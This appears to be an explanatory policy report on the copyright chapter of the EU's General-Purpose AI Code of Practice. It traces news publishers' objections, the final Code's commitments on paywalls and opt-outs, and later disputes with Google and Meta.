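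The opinion was more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. It rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online for free has implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them. Under the opinion, a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but it can infringe the publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall to fetch the article, or if its answer follows the original wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the article. These limits would apply with or without the Code, and they address the loss of readers that the EPC had complained about to the UK's competition authority.

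### Too strict or too weak

Other critics, including Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, thought the draft was too restrictive for AI companies. Technology companies had long objected to taking responsibility for other people's datasets, and they would still have some under the weakened measure.

The industry wanted a single opt-out signal that every crawler could follow. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a later blog post from the technology association CCIA, argues against relying on metadata attached to individual files, which the third draft had named as one possible kind of opt-out. Anyone can alter such metadata, websites routinely strip it out, and it does not reliably show who owns a work. CCIA would rather have standards bodies such as the IETF improve the existing protocols. This would be cheaper for developers, whose crawlers could check one small file per website, but it would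 not help a news agency whose reports appear on other companies' sites.

COMMUNIA welcomed some of the changes. The new rule on lawful access was close to its own view that developers need only avoid accessing works illegally. But COMMUNIA shared the publishers' complaint about the loss of transparency.

The EPC ended by declaring that "No Code would be better than one that legitimises non-compliance". This position had some practical basis. The AI Act's copyright duties would take effect in August 2025 with or without a Code. If no adequate code was ready by then, Article 56 of the Act allowed the Commission to adopt common rules itself, which would have bound every provider instead of only those that chose to sign. But publishers had no assurance that the Commission would be stricter than the chairs. Until it acted, they would also have lacked the draft's one firm promise on opt-outs, that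 signatories' crawlers would follow robots.txt.

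## The final Code and the July 2025 statement

The chairs delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025. They had strengthened several of the promises that the EPC had called too weak in March, and had removed one. On 30 July, the EPC and 39 other organisations rejected the Code.

### The copyright chapter

The final copyright chapter, by Peukert and Castets-Renard, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, consists of one commitment, to have a copyright policy, and five measures. Companies that sign make these promises:

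1. They write their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make people in the organisation responsible for it. Publishing a summary is optional.
2. When they crawl the web, they do not get around paywalls or similar barriers. They also stay away from websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
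3. Their crawlers follow robots.txt. They also comply with other machine-readable opt-out protocols, provided that a standards organisation has adopted the protocol, or that rightsholders widely use it and talks at EU level have produced general agreement on it. They publish information about their crawlers and their handling of opt-outs, and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes.
4. They build "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards to stop their models from reproducing training content unlawfully, and they prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning to users replaces the prohibition.
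5. They name a contact point and accept complaints from rightsholders about breaches of the chapter. They must handle these diligently and within a reasonable time.

The chairs also separated the Code from copyright law more firmly than before. A company that follows all five measures may still infringe copyright, and before copying anything in a member state, it must check that its policy complies with that state's version of the opt-out rule. Signatories acknowledge that copyright is based on "prior consent" unless an exception applies, which gives publishers back some of what they lost when the third draft dropped a similar recital. The acknowledgement falls well short of the duty to obtain licences that the EPC had asked for, but it makes it harder to argue that a developer could use the Code as a defence against a copyright claim.

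The EPC got very little on search. The chapter only encourages companies with a search engine to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a website's place in the index.

### Was the Code watered down?

The table compares the wording on the EPC's main objections in the last three texts.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | When crawling, "not circumvent" paywalls | When crawling, "not to circumvent" paywalls |
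| Robots.txt | Crawlers that "read and follow" it | The same, including later versions | The same, but later versions only if shown to be feasible |
| Other opt-outs | "best efforts", in line with industry standards | "best efforts", for standardised or generally agreed protocols | "identify and comply with" standardised or generally agreed protocols |
| Data the company did not crawl | "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain and check assurances | "reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers followed robots.txt | No commitment |
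| Copyright policy | Publish a summary | "encouraged" to publish a summary | "encouraged" to publish a summary |

The criticism that the Code was watered down applies best to the third draft. Bertuzzi (2025) described that draft as diluted on the day it appeared, in *AI copyright measures further diluted in EU code of practice*. Between March and July, the chairs mostly strengthened the copyright measures. The law firm Slaughter and May considered many of the final changes favourable to rightsholders, including the firm commitments on pirate sites and on opt-outs other than robots.txt.

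The change on opt-outs was a real concession. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Peukert had insisted throughout the drafting that companies could fully commit only to following robots.txt, because it was the only international standard available, and could promise no more than best efforts on everything else. Rightsholders and COMMUNIA, who agreed on little else, opposed this. COMMUNIA argued that the full commitment should also cover any later standard, and the chairs eventually accepted the point.

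However, the final Code added some protection for developers. Under the third draft, a protocol could qualify if it came from a cross-industry standards process. Now an international or European standards organisation must have adopted it, unless it qualifies through the EU-level talks. The firm commitment still does not cover opt-outs written in ordinary language, although publishers keep whatever legal right they have to use them.

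Whether the final Code's measure on lawful access is better than the second draft's depends on the publisher, and the EPC has both newspaper and book publishers as members. The second draft's "efforts" were vague but applied however a company got its data, while the final promise is firm but applies only to crawling. A newspaper with a paywall is better off with the final text, but a book publisher is probably worse off because the measure does not cover pirated libraries from file-sharing networks.

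Publishers clearly lost on data that a company did not crawl itself. Under the final Code, a company that buys a million news articles has no specific duty to ask the seller anything. According to COMMUNIA, Peukert said at the last plenary session that the chairs were considering dropping the duty because every group of stakeholders had criticised it. The rightsholders' coalition was one of the critics. It had complained in January about "flimsy warranties" and wanted a stricter duty.

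This deletion also weakens the commitments that the chairs had strengthened, because the rules on paywalls, pirate sites and opt-outs apply only when a company uses crawlers or has someone crawl on its behalf. They do not cover a company that takes the same articles from a ready-made collection. The chapter preserves publishers' rights under copyright law in this situation, but those rights may not cover crawling and training outside the EU.

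The final Code also abandoned the commitment to publish a policy summary, but COMMUNIA was wrong to think that it had abandoned every commitment to public disclosure. On opt-outs, the third draft had companies take "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain information about their crawlers, and gave publication only as an example of how to do it. The final text requires companies to publish that information.

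Technology companies disliked these changes. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that CCIA, the technology trade association, said the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. It considered the whole Code too prescriptive. Members of the European Parliament complained mainly about parts of the Code other than copyright. A group that included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss protested that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk. They wrote that most AI providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. Benifei also said, however, that lawmakers had secured important copyright protections.

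### The statement of 30 July

The European Publishers Council signed the joint statement of 30 July 2025 along with musicians' and actors' unions, film directors, literary translators, record companies and many others. (The European Producers Club, which also calls itself the EPC, is a separate signatory.) The coalition was much larger than the group of 16 organisations behind the January letter. It included the European Federation of Journalists, whose members often negotiate against publishers.

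The signatories rejected three documents: the Code, the Commission's guidelines on which companies count as GPAI providers and what they must do, and the template for the training-data summary, published six days earlier. They denied that the Code struck "a fair and workable balance" and wrote that Europe's creative industries were "being sold out". They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package and enforce Article 53 meaningfully. They also called on Parliament and the member states to challenge the process that had produced the package.

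Unlike the January letter, the statement does not discuss individual measures. Its central claim is that rightsholders' feedback was "largely ignored", to the "sole benefit" of AI developers. The claim of "sole benefit" is wrong, as CCIA's complaints suggest. Small companies now had to accept complaints, as the coalition had wanted in January, and the promise on other opt-outs had become firm. "Largely ignored" is more defensible, because it allows for those gains. Rightsholders had asked above all for licensing and for enough transparency to discover whether a developer had used their work, and they got little of either.

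The statement did not delay the Code. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed it on 1 August.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of the Code's copyright commitments. The AI Act still requires Meta and xAI to have a copyright policy.

Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) attributes the high number of signatures to a "subtle weakening of copyright enforcement" and to vague wording that leaves the AI Office plenty of discretion. This supports the publishers' complaint, even though Bruegel wants AI developers to have more freedom and calls copyright a "reactionary force". But its main example, that developers need to report only the most relevant websites, comes from the training-data template,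 which binds companies whether or not they sign the Code.

The Commission also made signing less risky. Slaughter and May quote its assurance that the AI Office would not reproach signatories for failing to meet every commitment immediately, and would treat them as acting in good faith. In any case, the AI Office could not enforce the Act's GPAI rules for new models until August 2026, and cannot enforce them for models already on the market until August 2027.

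### The missing list of opt-outs

The firm promise on other opt-outs had little content in July 2025 because the EU-level talks had not produced any agreed protocols. From December 2025 to January 2026, the Commission held a consultation to draw up a list of protocols that developers' crawlers should respect. According to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, the consultation covered seven candidates and revealed strong disagreement.

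Two stakeholder workshops were supposed to settle the matter. According to CCIA's *Copyright & AI*, participants of all kinds disagreed at the first, in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. There was still no agreed list when CCIA published this account on 2 September. It is unclear whether the EPC answered the consultation or attended the workshop, as no public record of either has turned up.

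CCIA objected to all seven protocols, and particularly to two that it believed the Commission favoured:

- The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed, lets a website reserve text and data mining against all crawlers at once. The publisher puts a short signal in a file on its server or in the pages themselves, and can add a link to its licence terms.
- The protocol of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) attaches the reservation to an individual file, such as a photograph, so that it can travel with the file to other websites.

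CCIA called TDMRep redundant and unworkable. It pointed out that TDMRep came from a community group at the web standards body W3C and is not an official W3C standard. That is a fair point, and it means TDMRep needs the EU-level talks to qualify under the Code. The charge of redundancy is less fair, because a TDMRep signal also covers training crawlers whose names the publisher does not know. Like robots.txt, TDMRep does not help a news agency whose reports appear on other companies' websites. CAWG might, but only if nobody removes the reservation from the file.

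CCIA also complained that AI developers were badly underrepresented in the workshops because the Commission had excluded technology trade associations. CCIA added that the Commission could only facilitate talks and had no power to impose a standard. The Code supports CCIA on this point, since a protocol from outside the standards organisations counts only if it is "generally agreed through an inclusive process" that involves AI providers.

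This gives developers considerable power to delay. As long as they withhold agreement, robots.txt remains the only opt-out they have clearly promised to follow. Publishers can also refuse, but they gain nothing by it. The chairs' July 2025 concession therefore depends on the cooperation of the companies it was supposed to bind.

### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

The July statement had asked Parliament to step in, and on 10 March 2026 Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI. It considered the existing law insufficient and called for full enforcement, easier licensing and fair payment. According to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026), Parliament also wanted a European register of every copyrighted work used to train AI models, which would record whether the rightsholder had opted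 out.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) welcomed the resolution but mostly promised to examine the issues. The Commission was preparing a review of the 2019 Copyright Directive, including the TDM exception, and would explore measures on licensing and to help rightsholders enforce their rights. It did not commit to Parliament's proposed presumption of use for developers with opaque training data.

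The most concrete item was a study, then nearly finished, on a register of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the content itself, so a developer could check a text or picture against the register no matter where it came from. For a news agency whose report appears on fifty newspaper sites, this would be far more useful than robots.txt. It would also cover data that a company had bought or downloaded without crawling, for which the Code now requires nothing. But the Commission was only studying whether such a register was feasible, and described it as a complement to other opt-outs.

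In October 2026 the Commission said it had sent requests for information to companies that had not published training-data summaries, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026).

### Google and Meta

Even a perfect list of opt-outs would not address much of what worries news publishers. Bruegel notes that the Code's copyright rules apply to training, not to the material a finished system fetches to answer a user's question. The EPC had already raised this problem with the UK's competition authority, and in 2025 it also raised it with the Commission in a confidential memorandum about Google.

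The Commission opened an investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. The European Publishers Council welcomed it the same day, arguing that AI Overviews and the more conversational AI Mode relied heavily on journalism while giving publishers no meaningful choice or fair payment. The Council has also filed a complaint against Google over the two features. Competition law suits this dispute better than the Code does, because even a publisher with a clear way to opt out cannot risk disappearing from Google's search results.

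The EPC's next dispute was with Meta. In October 2026 Meta announced new commercial terms, due to take effect on 30 October, that would let it crawl the websites of businesses with Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta soon removed the word "train" and limited the use of the content to "advertising and business products", but publishers still feared it could use their archives for AI. The EPC and other groups asked regulators to suspend the terms while they investigated. The EPC's executive director, Angela Mills Wade, said any use beyond the service a publisher had requested should need "separate, express authorisation".

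Meta rejected the publishers' reading and said they could still use robots.txt. Rijo points out that the new terms did not mention robots.txt. The disagreement matters because a company with contractual permission does not need the text and data mining exception, so opting out of the exception might not stop it. The Code would not have helped the publishers even if Meta had signed it, because its copyright chapter does not affect agreements between companies and rightsholders.

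Meta postponed the terms to 20 November and then, on 5 November, paused them indefinitely. By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions against them (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). The UK's competition authority had opened an investigation on 30 October, and Rijo (2026, *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*) expects its first round of evidence-gathering to last until January 2027. The investigation can cover Meta's existing terms as well as the paused ones. This matters to any publisher that advertises its subscriptions on Facebook, because the advertising terms still in force already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).
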